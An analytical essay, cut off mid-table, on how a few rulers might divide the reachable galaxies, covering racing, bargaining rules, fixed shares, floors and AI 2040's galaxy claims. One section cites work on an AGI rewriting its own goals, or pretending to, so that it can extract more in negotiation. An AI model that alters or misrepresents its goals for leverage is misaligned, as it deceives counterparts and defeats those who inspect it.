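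Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) calls it "pretty unclear" how much racing would waste, and asks whether anyone could quickly harvest most of a star's energy to launch more or faster probes. The Sun's rate of output suggests that this would be difficult. The Sun will take more than 8 billion years to release its energy as light, so a colony that captured all its light for a thousand years would use only about a ten-millionth of that energy. To use much more, racers would need a fast way to take a star apart and convert its matter into energy. Sandberg's calculations assume that mature technology could do this, while Hanson expects such large projects to be too slow for colonists at the front.

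In Forethought's worst case, racing uses up much of the possible value of the future and favours "locust" values, meaning a drive only to acquire and consume. The researchers propose that every probe carry a superintelligent AI that enforces rules against wasteful racing.

Racing could also waste resources by making rulers use them too early. Computation needs less energy as the universe cools, and Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too soon could reduce what they can achieve by a factor of 10^30. A ruler who expects a rival to take any star he leaves idle has a reason to use it now.

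Rulers gain more from agreeing not to race when they expect a race to waste more. If two equal linear rulers expect it to waste half the endowment, each expects to get 25% of the endowment from racing, and both prefer any division that gives each more than that. If they expect it to waste a ten-millionth, the bargaining range is only a ten-millionth of the endowment wide, and a small disagreement about who is faster would eliminate it.

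Hanson (2008) later wrote that how our descendants treat the resources they find will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. For a handful of rulers, that era is probably before the first launches, while they all live in the Solar System and a message takes hours at most to reach a rival. After launch, new instructions would have to catch up with probes already travelling at nearly the speed of light.

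## How preferences change the bargain

Rulers who would rather settle than fight still have to choose one division out of many. If one ruler would win a war 70% of the time and the war would destroy a fifth of the endowment, both would rather accept any division that gives him between 56% and 76% than fight. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing within such a range.

### Nash's rule and two linear rulers

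The *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility over the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. To find it, we need each side's utility from every possible agreement and from the disagreement point.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the four conditions behind it:

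1. No other agreement would make one side better off without making the other worse off.
2. Two sides in identical positions get the same.
3. The result doesn't depend on the units in which we write down a side's utility.
4. If some of the agreements the two sides passed over turn out to be impossible, they keep the one they chose.

Nash proved that no other rule meets all four. He meant the rule as a prediction of what rational negotiators would do, though it can also serve as advice to an arbitrator. A model by Ariel Rubinstein gives the prediction some support. In it, two players take turns proposing how to divide something, and as they become more patient, their agreement approaches the one Nash's rule predicts.

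Suppose two linear rulers would fight if talks failed. As before, A expects *p*(1 − *d*) from a war and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), where *p* is A's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the endowment that the war would destroy. If A gets a share *x*, the product of their gains is

[*x* − *p*(1 − *d*)] × [1 − *x* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)].

The two brackets always add up to *d*, so their product is largest when they are equal. Each ruler therefore gains *d*/2, and A's share is *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*/2. With *p* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.2, A gets 56% + 10% = 66%, and B gets 34%.

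The weaker ruler negotiates a larger share of the resources when war would be more destructive. A ruler with a 1% chance of winning gets 10.8% if war would destroy a fifth of everything, but barely more than 1% if it would destroy almost nothing. The stronger ruler's share rises by 1 − *d* percentage points for every point he adds to his chance of winning, where *d* is the fraction war would destroy. Both rulers therefore have a reason to keep arming while they negotiate, especially if war would destroy little.

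### When one ruler cares less about each extra star

Suppose A's utility is linear in his share, *x*, but B's utility is his share raised to a power *a* between 0 and 1. With *a* = 0.5, B has to quadruple his share to double his utility. If both get nothing when talks fail, the product to maximise is *x*(1 − *x*)^*a*. At the maximum, a small increase in *x* raises the first factor by the same percentage as it lowers the second, so 1/*x* = *a*/(1 − *x*) and *x* = 1/(1 + *a*). A gets two thirds when *a* is 0.5, and 91% when *a* is 0.1.

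B gets the smaller share because it has less to gain by holding out. At an even split, A would risk a 2% chance of the talks collapsing to get one more percentage point, while B would risk only 1%. When A has two thirds, each would risk about 1.5% for another point.

A logarithmic ruler gets a smaller share if failed talks would leave him with almost nothing. Suppose he and a linear ruler are dividing 10^20 stars, and each would keep one star if talks failed. The Nash bargaining solution then gives the logarithmic ruler 2.3% of the stars. If each would instead keep a tenth of the stars, he gets 38%.

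A satiable ruler can do better than either. Suppose his utility rises in proportion to his share up to a fraction *k* of the endowment, with *k* below one half, and then stops. For a share *y* up to *k*, the product of the two rulers' gains is proportional to *y*(1 − *y*), which rises until *y* reaches one half, so it is still rising at *k*. Past *k* he gains nothing more while the linear ruler loses, so the product falls. The satiable ruler therefore gets exactly *k*, which is all he wants, and the linear ruler gets the rest.

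A ruler who needs only a billion stars out of 10^20 can get them even if he is weak. If the alternative to a deal were a war that destroyed nothing, he would still get his full billion as long as his chance of winning was better than about one in 50 billion.

The mixed ruler described earlier, whose preferences turn linear at 10^12 stars, bargains much harder when stars are abundant. Against a linear ruler, with each getting one star if they fail to agree, he gets about 4% of an endowment of 10^11 stars and almost exactly half of an endowment of 10^20.

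Impatience also reduces a ruler's share. In Rubinstein's model, if offers follow one another quickly and both players value shares linearly, their shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates. A ruler who discounts the future at 2% a year gets 20% of the resources when bargaining with one who discounts it at 0.5%.

### Aversion to risk as a weakness, with exceptions

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved a general version of this in 1981. As Kıbrıs explains their theorem, a bargainer does better when his opponent is more averse to risk but ranks the sure outcomes in the same order. Kıbrıs adds in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (2002) that later work extended the theorem to any number of bargainers. For example, suppose five rulers get nothing unless they all agree. If four are linear and the fifth has *a* = 0.5, each linear ruler gets 22.2% and the fifth gets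 11.1%. However, Tomasik points out that with more than two parties, some might break away and make their own deal.

The theorem assumes that one bargainer is more cautious about every gamble. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) shows that the conclusion can reverse if he is more cautious about almost every gamble but not all of them. Take a ruler who gets 99% of his possible utility from the first 1% of the endowment and values everything after that linearly. He is neutral about any gamble that leaves him at least 1%. A ruler with *a* = 0.5 is more cautious about all of those gambles, yet against a linear rival he gets a third of the endowment, while the first ruler gets only 1%. Under Nash's rule, fear of bad outcomes, above all of the talks collapsing, weakens a bargainer, but caution about gambles between good outcomes doesn't.

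Caution can also improve a ruler's terms if the agreement is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that might leave a player worse off than if the talks had failed. The more risk-averse he is, the more the other side has to offer him. Suppose a ruler believes that if he disarms, there is a 10% chance that his rival will cheat and leave him with a tenth of what he holds now. With linear utility, he would need the deal to raise his holding by at least 10% when it works, and with logarithmic utility, by at least 29%. If rulers can't make their agreements secure, the cautious ones may demand more before they agree.

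### The same bargains under other rules

Critics of Nash's rule have mostly attacked the fourth condition, that agreements the two sides passed over shouldn't affect the outcome. Kalai and Smorodinsky dropped it in 1975. Their rule uses each side's *aspiration*, the most it could get from any deal the other would accept. It moves both sides the same fraction of the way from the disagreement point to their aspirations, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

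The two linear rulers facing war have aspirations of 76% and 44%. Each gets the share halfway between his fallback and his aspiration, so A gets 66%, as under Nash's rule. When A is linear and B has *a* = 0.5, A's share *x* must satisfy *x* = √(1 − *x*), so he gets 62% instead of the two thirds he would get under Nash's rule. A ruler who is satiated at a share *k* of the endowment gets *k*/(1 + *k*), which is less than he wants. If *k* is 40%, he gets 28.6%.

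*Rational Bargaining* (2026) argues for a third rule, the *relative utilitarian solution*, and recommends teaching it alongside the other two. Each side's utility is scaled from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at its aspiration, and the two sides choose the agreement with the largest sum of scaled utilities.

In each row of the table, a ruler bargains with a rival whose utility is linear in resources. Both get nothing if they don't agree, except in the last row, where each keeps one star out of 10^20.

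| Ruler | Share under Nash | Share under Kalai-Smorodinsky | Share under relative utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 50% | any division |
| *a* = 0.5 | 33% | 38% | 25% |
| *a* = 0.1 | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Satiable at 40% | 40% | 29% | 40% |
| Satiable at 60% | 50% | 38% | 60% |
| Logarithmic | 2.3% | 6.1% | 2.2% |

All three rules favour a linear ruler over one whose utility keeps rising but levels off. They differ in how they treat satiable rulers, and the relative utilitarian rule doesn't single out a division when both rulers are linear. The rulers would therefore care which rule they used. A linear ruler would want the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule against a satiable rival with a large satiation point, and the relative utilitarian rule against a logarithmic rival.

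### Posing as insatiable

If rulers with linear preferences get more, others have a reason to claim that their preferences are linear too. A ruler with *a* = 0.5 who convinces a linear rival of this gets half the endowment instead of a third. If both rulers have *a* = 0.5, one who successfully pretends gets two thirds instead of half, but if both pretend, they split the endowment evenly again.

Kıbrıs reports Crawford and Varian's (1979) result that under Nash's rule, each side does best to claim as little risk aversion as it can, whatever the other claims. With a single good to divide, both claim linear preferences and split it equally. This result assumes that nobody can credibly claim to be risk-seeking. A ruler who did would gain little, because if lotteries were allowed, Nash's rule would give him and a linear rival a coin toss for everything, which a logarithmic ruler would strongly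 dislike.

Rulers dividing several goods, such as planets and starlight, can still make useful trades even if they misreport their preferences. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied a game in which both sides choose what utility function to report. Its stable outcomes include the divisions that a competitive market would produce if both sides started with equal budgets and traded on their real preferences.

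A rival can test a ruler's claim to have linear preferences by letting the talks come close to collapse. The logarithmic ruler who would get 2.3% if he were honest would get half if his rival believed he was linear. To make that gain, he would accept at most a 7% chance of ending up with one star, while a linear ruler in his place would accept up to 95%. So the pretense works only if nobody dares to test it, or if the rival believes that a test could make the talks collapse.

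Secrecy about attitudes to risk may protect cautious rulers, even if they don't lie. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) considers a prize that two players can't divide. If their attitudes to risk are private, but each is known to prefer a 50–50 lottery to disagreement, then any procedure that treats them alike and wastes nothing has to give them that lottery, so a very cautious player gets the same chance as a bold one. Osborne modelled two sides that each hold out until one gives way, with neither sure of the other's preferences, and found cases in which a bargainer would want to seem more risk-averse than he is.

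### Becoming insatiable

A ruler could go further and change what he wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, make this argument about an artificial general intelligence that can rewrite its own goals. In their example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that changes itself so that it would suffer enormously from getting less than $80 will probably get $80, since the other agent prefers $20 to nothing. If both agents make this change, they can't agree and get nothing.

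Miller and colleagues expect a mixture of aggressive and passive agents in such situations. If two ordinary agents would split the $100 evenly, the mixture is stable when 60% of agents insist on $80. Both kinds then average $32, compared with $50 if nobody had changed. A handful of rulers who all know one another would probably race to change first, because a ruler facing a fixed demand for 80% does best to accept 20%.

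Changing its preferences helps an agent in negotiations only if others can see the change, and the agent would rather pretend to change than do so. It might also plan to change back once it had the resources. Miller and colleagues therefore expect others to look for evidence that is hard to fake, which makes changing preferences less useful. A machine's code is easier to inspect than a person's mind, so a ruler might leave his own preferences alone and send a machine with a fixed demand to negotiate. His rivals would then want proof that he couldn't replace the machine.

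Changing one's goals makes sense only if it serves the old ones, which gives a satiable ruler a strong reason to keep his. Under Nash's rule, a ruler who wants less than half the endowment already gets all he wants from a linear rival and has little use for more. Changing his goals would also put what he has at risk, since he might then fight over stars he didn't need before. He might still want extra stars for security or for influence over his neighbour. But a fixed demand for his billion stars would serve him better than new goals, because a linear rival loses almost nothing by agreeing to that demand.

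A logarithmic ruler has more to gain from a larger share, but adopting linear preferences would be a dangerous way to get it. If he ended up with half the endowment, he would then stake it all on a 51% chance of the whole, a gamble he would previously have refused at any chance below 98.5%. He too would do better by making a fixed demand or by bluffing.

### Dividing by strength

Tomasik suggests a simpler method, in which each side's share roughly matches its probability of winning if the sides fought until one had everything. With the earlier odds, the stronger ruler gets 70%, rather than the 66% he gets under Nash's rule. Both divisions are inside the bargaining range. Nash's rule splits the savings from peace equally, while Tomasik's method splits them in proportion to each side's chance of winning. Kıbrıs describes a version of Nash's rule that weights each side's gain by its bargaining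 power, and it gives the same division as Tomasik's method if the weights are the chances of winning.

When war would destroy almost nothing, the two methods agree about linear rulers but disagree sharply about others. Tomasik's method divides resources by each ruler's chance of winning a war, which doesn't depend on how quickly his wants level off. Suppose a linear and a logarithmic ruler are equally strong, and the loser of a costless war would keep one star. Tomasik's method gives each of them half. Nash's rule gives the logarithmic ruler only about 2.5%, because he is much more averse to the risk of losing. A logarithmic ruler should therefore insist on dividing by strength, and he has good reason to keep his preferences out of the talks.

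The method also gives a strong but satiable ruler more than he can use, so it works best as a starting point for trade. Tomasik uses Nash's rule when the two sides' values partly overlap. In his example, deep ecologists have an 80% chance of winning everything, animal welfare advocates have a 20% chance, and total victory scores 100 for either side. With the trade-off he assumes between their aims, the best compromise scores about 88 for the ecologists and 34 for the welfare advocates, so the weaker side gains more from the deal.

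Chances of winning are also hard to estimate because they depend on how fast each side will grow. Tomasik compares a faction to the founders of a young company deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. A ruler whose industry is growing faster than his rivals' has a similar reason to delay a settlement, while his rivals have reason to insist on one now.

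People who own no machines have no chance of winning, so division by strength gives them nothing unless a ruler chooses to provide for them. Tomasik dislikes this feature of power-weighted compromise but sees no way to avoid it.

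## Rules for dividing the endowment

If rulers divide the endowment by strength, each has a reason to keep arming until the day of the division. A *fixed share* removes that reason by assigning each ruler, in advance, a percentage of the endowment that stays the same as the total grows. Two linear rulers could agree to take half each before either knew how many stars that was, but they would first have to agree on what to measure.

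### Stars, energy or sky

Stars are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of value. A dim red star with a tenth of the Sun's mass counts as much as the Sun, and the thin gas between galaxies, which holds more ordinary matter than all the stars do, is left out.

Usable energy is closer to what most rulers would want, but the amount depends on technology that nobody has yet. Matter dropped into a black hole would release at least 57 times as much energy as the same matter in a star. If two rulers split the endowment evenly by starlight and then learned to use black holes, the ruler whose territory has more gas could end up with far more than half of the energy.

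They could avoid this by pooling all the energy they ever collected and taking half each. But then each would supply all the energy for his own work and keep only half of the proceeds. A ruler who could use one star's worth of energy to collect 1.5 would get back only 0.75, so he wouldn't do it.

Dividing the sky mostly avoids both problems. Each ruler takes everything in certain directions from the Sun, as far out as his ships can go. The border depends only on a star map, and each ruler develops his region with his own resources and keeps what he gets from it. On the largest scales matter is spread almost evenly, so two halves of the sky hold nearly equal amounts of stars and gas, whichever turns out to matter. The halves differ more nearby, because Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, can be on only one side of the line. A patient linear ruler would hardly care about this difference, but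 an impatient one cares mostly about what is close. One ruler could draw the line and let the other pick a side.

### Why an early percentage stops the race

If each star belongs to whoever reaches it first, a ruler can take stars from his rival by burning more of his material to travel faster. Under a fixed share, each star already belongs to one of them, so extra speed takes nothing from the rival. Faster ships still reach more galaxies before the expansion of space carries those galaxies out of reach, so each ruler chooses the speed that gets the most out of his own region. That speed may be much lower than the speed needed to beat a rival.

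The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) compares "Eudaimonians", colonists who want to fill the universe with welfare, with "Locusts". If Locusts would otherwise take almost everything, an even split without waste could be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly. But the post argues that Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive in a race, because they could travel to the farthest galaxies at nearly the maximum speed and only then start producing welfare. If that is right, an agreed split would save them only the resources the race would waste, and nobody knows how much that is.

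The agreement also has to cover the Solar System, because a ruler with a large enough material lead could ignore any promise about galaxies. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company could grab unowned resources in the Solar System and turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority, and mentions a billionfold increase in energy.

Rulers can also agree on shares more easily before anyone knows who will be ahead. Suppose two linear rulers are equally likely to take the lead, and whoever does would win a war nine times out of ten. Before either is ahead, each expects waiting to yield half of the resources, minus whatever a war would destroy, so both should accept an even split. Once one of them is ahead, he expects about 90% of the resources from a war that destroys little, so he has no reason to accept half.

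### Leaving it to chance

Rulers who can't agree on which galaxies are better could allot them at random. Suppose a machine divides a billion galaxies between two rulers by flipping a fair coin for each one. Each ruler expects 500 million. The standard deviation, or typical distance from that number, is √*n*/2 for *n* galaxies, which here is about 15,800, or 0.0016% of the total. A ruler's share would differ from half by more than 0.005 percentage points only about once in 600 tries.

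Differences in galaxy size make the division slightly less exact. If a tenth of the galaxies held 90% of the stars, the typical deviation would be 0.0045%, compared with 0.0016% for equal galaxies. If there are 10^20 stars in all, even 0.0016% is about 6,000 Milky Ways' worth. A linear ruler would care about losing that many stars, but he is just as likely to gain them.

Random allocation is much less reliable for tiny shares. Someone entitled to a billionth of those galaxies would get one on average, but has a 37% chance of getting none. He would do better with a *floor*, a guaranteed minimum holding that the rulers set before dividing the rest.

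### One case under five rules

Suppose rulers A and B have linear preferences, and ruler C is satiable and needs 1% of the endowment. If the three fought until one had everything, A would win 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The table shows how they would fare under five rules. Resources count as idle if C holds them and has no use for them.

| Rule | A | B | C | Idle on average | What a ruler gains by misrepresenting |
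|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 32.3% | nothing |
| Shares by power | 60% | 30% | 10% | 9% | his strength |
| Floor of 1% for C, the rest split | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | none | his needs, if nothing caps the floor |
| Equal lottery for everything | 33.3% on average | 33.3% on average | 33.3% on average | 33% | nothing |
| Ten releases, each split like the floor | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | none | depends on the later rounds |

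An equal three-way split gives C 33 times what he can use. A and B each lose about 16 percentage points compared with the floor, and nobody benefits from their loss unless C passes his surplus on. C has no use for payment in stars, but he might want a promise of safety or a say in how A and B treat the people in their galaxies. Nobody can change the shares by lying about what they want, because the division doesn't depend on it.

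Ruler A prefers division by power, while ruler B would do better with equal thirds. Under division by power, a ruler again gains nothing by lying about his preferences, but he can increase his share by building weapons. A ruler with linear utility values a sure 60% as much as a 60% chance of everything. So if shares are proportional to spending on weapons, he has the same reason to spend as in Tullock's contest, where his chance of winning everything is proportional to his spending. The rulers could prevent this by basing shares on their strengths at a date that has already passed.

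The floor satisfies C completely and leaves no resources unused, but A may refuse it. If a war would destroy a fraction *d* of the endowment, A expects 60% × (1 − *d*) from fighting, which is more than the 49.5% he gets under the floor unless *d* is at least 17.5%. Splitting the other 99% in proportion to strength would solve this, giving A 66%, B 33% and C 1%. Each ruler then does better than he would even in a war that destroyed nothing. C gives up a 10% chance of winning for the certainty of all he needs, and A and B share the nine percentage points he would have wasted.

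In an equal lottery for everything, C has only a one-in-three chance of getting the 1% he needs, and if he wins, 99% of the endowment goes unused. A and B, the linear rulers, are indifferent between this lottery and equal thirds. A lottery works much better if C first gets his 1% and A and B then toss a coin for the rest. The toss is worth exactly as much to each of them as a sure 49.5%, and it leaves one large owner instead of two. If A and B would otherwise each use 5% of their holdings to guard against the other, a sure half of the rest would be worth only about 47% of the endowment to each, so both would prefer the toss.

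If the loser of the coin toss kept only one star, logarithmic rulers would each accept a tiny guaranteed fraction of the endowment instead of the toss. If the loser kept 1%, each would accept no less than a guaranteed 9.9%. A modest minimum for the loser therefore makes a lottery far more acceptable, though a cautious ruler would still much prefer a guaranteed half.

Releasing the endowment in stages leads to the same final shares as releasing it at once if the rulers divide every stage in the same way. The main advantage of stages is that the rulers can correct mistakes. Suppose C takes his 1% from the first tenth, then discovers after the third tenth that he is a linear ruler, like the mixed ruler whose preferences change at 10^12 stars. If the three divide the other seven tenths equally, C ends up with 24.3% and A and B with 37.8% each. A single early division would have left C with 1%.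 A and B have an obvious reason to oppose stages, since C is already satisfied with 1% and could only come to want more.

Delay loses almost nothing at first, because so few galaxies pass out of reach each year. The bigger danger is that early winners may be able to take the later rounds. Suppose the rulers divide the endowment a tenth at a time according to strength, and strength rises with the square of what a ruler holds, as it does in a contest where *r* is 2. If rulers A, B and C get 60%, 30% and 10% of the first tenth, they get 78%, 20% and 2% of the second, and A gets 99% of the last. A finishes with about 91% of the endowment, B with 8% and C with 1.4%. If strength rose only in proportion to holdings, the shares would stay at 60%, 30% and 10% throughout. So the fairness of a staged release depends on the rule for its last stages, and rulers can't easily commit to a rule that they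 plan to reconsider.

### A floor that rewards honesty

If every ruler gets whatever he claims to need before the rest is divided, A and B will both claim to need everything. In *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences* (1991), the economist Yves Sprumont studied a rule that avoids this. Each person reports the amount he would most like. If the reports add up to more than there is, the *uniform rule* sets one cap for everybody, chosen so that the shares use up the total. Anyone who asks for less than the cap gets what he asks for, and everyone else gets the cap.

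If A, B and C report 100%, 100% and 1%, the cap is 49.5%, so A and B each receive 49.5% and C receives 1%. This is the same result as granting the floor and splitting the rest. The rule works like pouring water at the same rate into containers of different sizes, with the others continuing to fill after one is full.

Suppose five rulers want 1%, 5%, 30%, 100% and 100% of the endowment. An equal split would give each 20%. The first two want less than that, so they get 1% and 5%, which leaves enough for the other three to have 31.3% each. The third wants only 30%, so he gets 30%. The last two split the remaining 64% and get 32% each.

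No ruler gains by lying. A linear ruler already gets the cap. Claiming more doesn't raise it, and claiming less either changes nothing or reduces his share. A ruler who wants less than the cap gets all he wants, so he can't gain by lying. Sprumont proved that this is the only rule under which nobody can do better by lying, no other division would make someone better off without making someone else worse off, and swapping the participants' names just swaps their shares.

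His proof assumes that people have an ideal amount and dislike getting more or less than that. This assumption suits dividing work better than dividing stars, since a ruler can ignore a star he doesn't need. The argument that a ruler never does worse by reporting his preferences honestly still holds if he is indifferent to extra stars, though some lies wouldn't hurt him either.

Cautious rulers do much better under the uniform rule than under Nash's rule. A ruler with logarithmic utility always wants more, so he honestly reports wanting 100% of the endowment, as a ruler with linear utility does. When the two divide the endowment, he gets half, whereas Nash's rule could leave him with 2.3%. He has no reason to hide his fear of losing, because his share doesn't depend on it.

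The rule is vulnerable to collusion, which matters a great deal when there are only a few rulers. Suppose A offers C protection in return for a false report. C claims that he wants everything, so the cap falls to 33.3% and each ruler gets a third. C loses nothing by keeping the 1% he needs and handing the other 32.3% to A, who now has 65.7%, while B has fallen from 49.5% to 33.3%. B could make C a counter-offer, and the two linear rulers would then bid for C's cooperation. The rulers could prevent such deals by banning transfers, but the ban would also prevent useful trades.

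An equal cap is also the same for strong and weak rulers, which is a problem if A can win a war. *Strategy-Proof Allotment Rules* (Barberà, Jackson and Neme, 1997) describes a wider family of rules that let some people start with larger claims and still give nobody a reason to lie. One such rule produces the split of 66%, 33% and 1% if the rulers set weights of 60, 30 and 10 in advance.

### Claims for everyone in *AI 2040*

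Some of the most concrete proposals for dividing space come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). It recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down together and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team moved the division of galaxies out of the main text because they worried that descriptions of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington. It appears in an epilogue and in a supplement called the Space Governance Plan. The account below relies on how supporters and critics quote and describe the proposals.

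In the epilogue, people get claims on space resources and can sell them for assets on Earth, so the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI largely carries over into permanent ownership of the cosmos. Some people buy up other people's galaxies, and those who sell stay very rich by 2026 standards. The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone may sell, but calls even that somewhat paternalistic. It also suggests releasing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. The epilogue mentions a plan to give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically.

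The supplement also limits what owners may do. A commenter on *AI 2040* points out that, according to the supplement, even superintelligent AI might need time to reflect before it could define torture and slavery exactly. Forethought adds that the supplement discusses using markets and votes to decide which acts are harmful enough to ban. The supplement suggests enforcing property rights with a machine guard on every probe, which raises the separate question of whether any division would last.

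"And so on" could mean very different schedules for the staged release. If each wait is ten times as long as the last, the tenth release comes 10 billion years from now, when more than four fifths of the galaxies within reach today will be unreachable. The rulers could avoid that loss by sending neutral machines to every galaxy now and deciding later who owns what. A decision sent by radio within a few million years would reach nearly all of them, but everyone would have to trust the machines in the meantime.

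An equal claim would be worth something to almost everybody. Dividing the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach among 8 billion people would give each person 2.5. One informal guess puts the price of an average galaxy between $250 and $25,000. The higher figure is what each galaxy would cost if all of them together were worth as much as everything people own today, about $500 trillion, and the lower figure is 1% of that. The argument for the lower limit is that if galaxies sold for less, whoever held power a thousand years later could call the sale unfair and reverse it.

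Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would buy 3.2% of the galaxies at the higher of those prices. At the lower price, all the galaxies would cost $5 trillion and billionaires could buy every one, though their bidding would push the price up.

Many people would have good reason to sell their claims. Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away, so someone who values each year 2% less than the one before would gain by selling a claim on it at any price. The buyers would be patient people whose wants don't level off. If they made up a tenth of the population and everybody were equally rich, each buyer would end up with 25 galaxies instead of 2.5, and ownership would still be spread across a tenth of the population. Sales would put the endowment into a few hands only if the buyers started out with very unequal wealth, as they would.

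### Objections to selling, and some replies

One critic of the epilogue compares it with the privatisation of Russian state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ordinary Russians received shares and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a small group had control. The comparison is partly fair, because nobody knows what a galaxy is worth and people could easily sell for far too little. But they would be less desperate than many Russians were. In the scenario, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, a public dividend pays everyone $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million a year by 2035.

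The same critic argues that the stakes are lifespans rather than luxuries. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so the owner of one galaxy would run out of energy and die about a thousand times sooner. This argument is strong for someone who values each extra year as much as the one before, but it won't persuade someone who would be happy with a few million years, since a single star could keep one human body alive for far longer than that.

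The proposed remedy is to make claims inalienable, meaning that their owners can't sell them, pledge them as collateral or lease them out for a thousand years. The law already protects organs and Social Security benefits in a similar way. One objection is that a ban would block trades that help both sides. The critic replies that people can't sell themselves into slavery either, even willingly, and doubts that many claims would go unused, since an owner could at least mine his share and send the output home.

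Only about a tenth of the reachable galaxies are close enough for a craft to go there and come back, so the owner of any other galaxy could never bring anything home. If trading galaxies were banned, a satiable person who owned a distant one would probably leave it empty. The ban would also stop a person who needs planets from swapping with one who needs starlight, although each could gain a lot. Allowing swaps of one galaxy for another, and banning only sales for assets on Earth, would save some of these gains. But people would look for ways around the rule, for example by swapping a rich galaxy for a poor one and secretly taking payment for the difference.

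The critic also suggests leaving most of space unallocated. People would divide everything within 1,000 light years of the Sun now, and some future competition or civic process would assign each later 1,000-light-year-thick shell. The first sphere contains at most about 17 million stars, or one for every 480 people alive today, so this is far stricter than the supplement's first release of 10%. The Milky Way would fill only the first few dozen shells, and most of the shells between it and Andromeda would be nearly empty.

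Someone replied that people could gain a larger share of any later round by copying themselves. If each person gets an equal claim, one person who doubles the number of his copies 33 times has more than 8 billion of them and gets more than half of the next shell. He could also raise huge numbers of children who share his aims. The critic would count all copies of a person as one claimant and treat forcing one's values on children as a violation of their rights. Counting copies together seems workable while they are new, but it is less clear what to do after a thousand years, when two copies may have little in common except their memories of childhood.

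People could also use what they already own to improve their own minds and win the later contests. The critic accepts that later rounds would need some adjustment for this and thinks one could be designed. Another commenter is much more pessimistic, arguing that property is power, so beyond some point the rich use it to take more, whether by changing laws or openly. If so, neither inalienable claims nor open shells would be enough, because a large early inequality would decide the later rounds.

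*On Owning Galaxies* rejects the whole discussion, calling it a failure of imagination to suppose that company shares will one day buy moons and galaxies. A commenter on the piece agrees that property rights might not survive, but defends planning for the case in which they do. An AI that follows its maker's instructions, rather than some ideal of the common good, may have no reason to redistribute anything.

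People who expect to keep whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives also have a reason to take reckless risks now and to fight safety measures that might delay their gains. The supplement warns of a similar problem, in which people who expect a division by bargaining power spend the crucial years competing for position. Critics reply that claims anyone can buy with old wealth create the same incentive. The supplement's staged release weakens this incentive somewhat, because less depends on any one moment.

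### When the claimants are few

The AI Futures Project wrote its plan to prevent a tiny group from controlling the only superintelligent machines. Its proposal to give everyone a claim on the endowment depends on the plan succeeding. If the plan fails and five rulers divide the endowment among themselves, some of the problems with claims disappear and others get worse.

If the rulers agree to divide the endowment among a fixed list of names, a ruler can't get more by copying himself, because all his copies will have to live off his one share. The rulers would still need a rule for what happens when one of them dies or when his copies come into conflict.

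Allowing sales of claims is more dangerous among a few rulers than among billions of people. When eight billion people hold claims, one person's sale hardly affects the others, and the argument for a ban is that it protects the seller. Among three rulers, C could sell his third to A and make A nearly twice as strong as B, so a ban would protect B. The seller may also get a poor price, because there are at most two buyers, who can agree not to bid against each other.

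Votes on later releases would also work badly. If three linear rulers decide each tenth by majority, A and B can split it equally and leave C with nothing. C can then offer B 60%, and A can offer C more than the remaining 40%. Whatever the division, a majority would prefer a different one. Requiring all three to agree would stop this, but any ruler could then block a release until he got better terms, and the outcome would again depend on who could best tolerate having no deal.

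Everyone else would depend on the rulers' generosity. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* reassures people who fear a takeover by oligarchs that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, and jokes that at worst they would own a moon in one of his galaxies. A ruler with a fifth of 10^20 stars who gave away a tenth of them could give every living person 250 million. But that ruler could change his mind. If all the rulers set a floor before the division, guaranteeing everyone a minimum share, it would not depend on any one ruler's character. A floor of one star for each living person would take less than a ten-billionth of the endowment, although the people it would protect would have no power to demand it.

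## Whether a division would hold

No higher authority can enforce an agreement among the rulers, so it will last only while everyone strong enough to break it prefers to keep it. A fixed share protects a ruler only while the others expect to lose by taking it from him, and the people a floor protects can't defend it themselves. The balance of strength behind the agreement will probably change.

### When the odds change

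Suppose two linear rulers, A and B, split the endowment evenly when each has a 50% chance of winning a war. Some years later, A's machines have improved and the odds are 60:40 in his favor. If war destroyed nothing, A could now expect 60% of the endowment from fighting, 10 percentage points more than his share. For a logarithmic ruler in A's place, going from 50% to 60% of the endowment would add only 0.4% of the difference in utility between owning one star and owning everything.

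The two would therefore take very different risks for the extra tenth. Suppose A can demand 60% instead of accepting half, but the quarrel might leave him with a single star. If his utility is linear, he makes the demand whenever the risk of that outcome is below one in six, whereas if it is logarithmic, he does so only when the risk is below about one in 250.

Because war would destroy some fraction *d* of the endowment, A prefers his half to fighting until his chance of winning passes 0.5/(1 − *d*), which is more than 0.5. The table shows how long that takes if the two start with equal industries, A's doubles every seven months and B's every eight, and each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of their combined industry.

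| War would destroy | A keeps to an even split until his chance of winning passes | Time until then |
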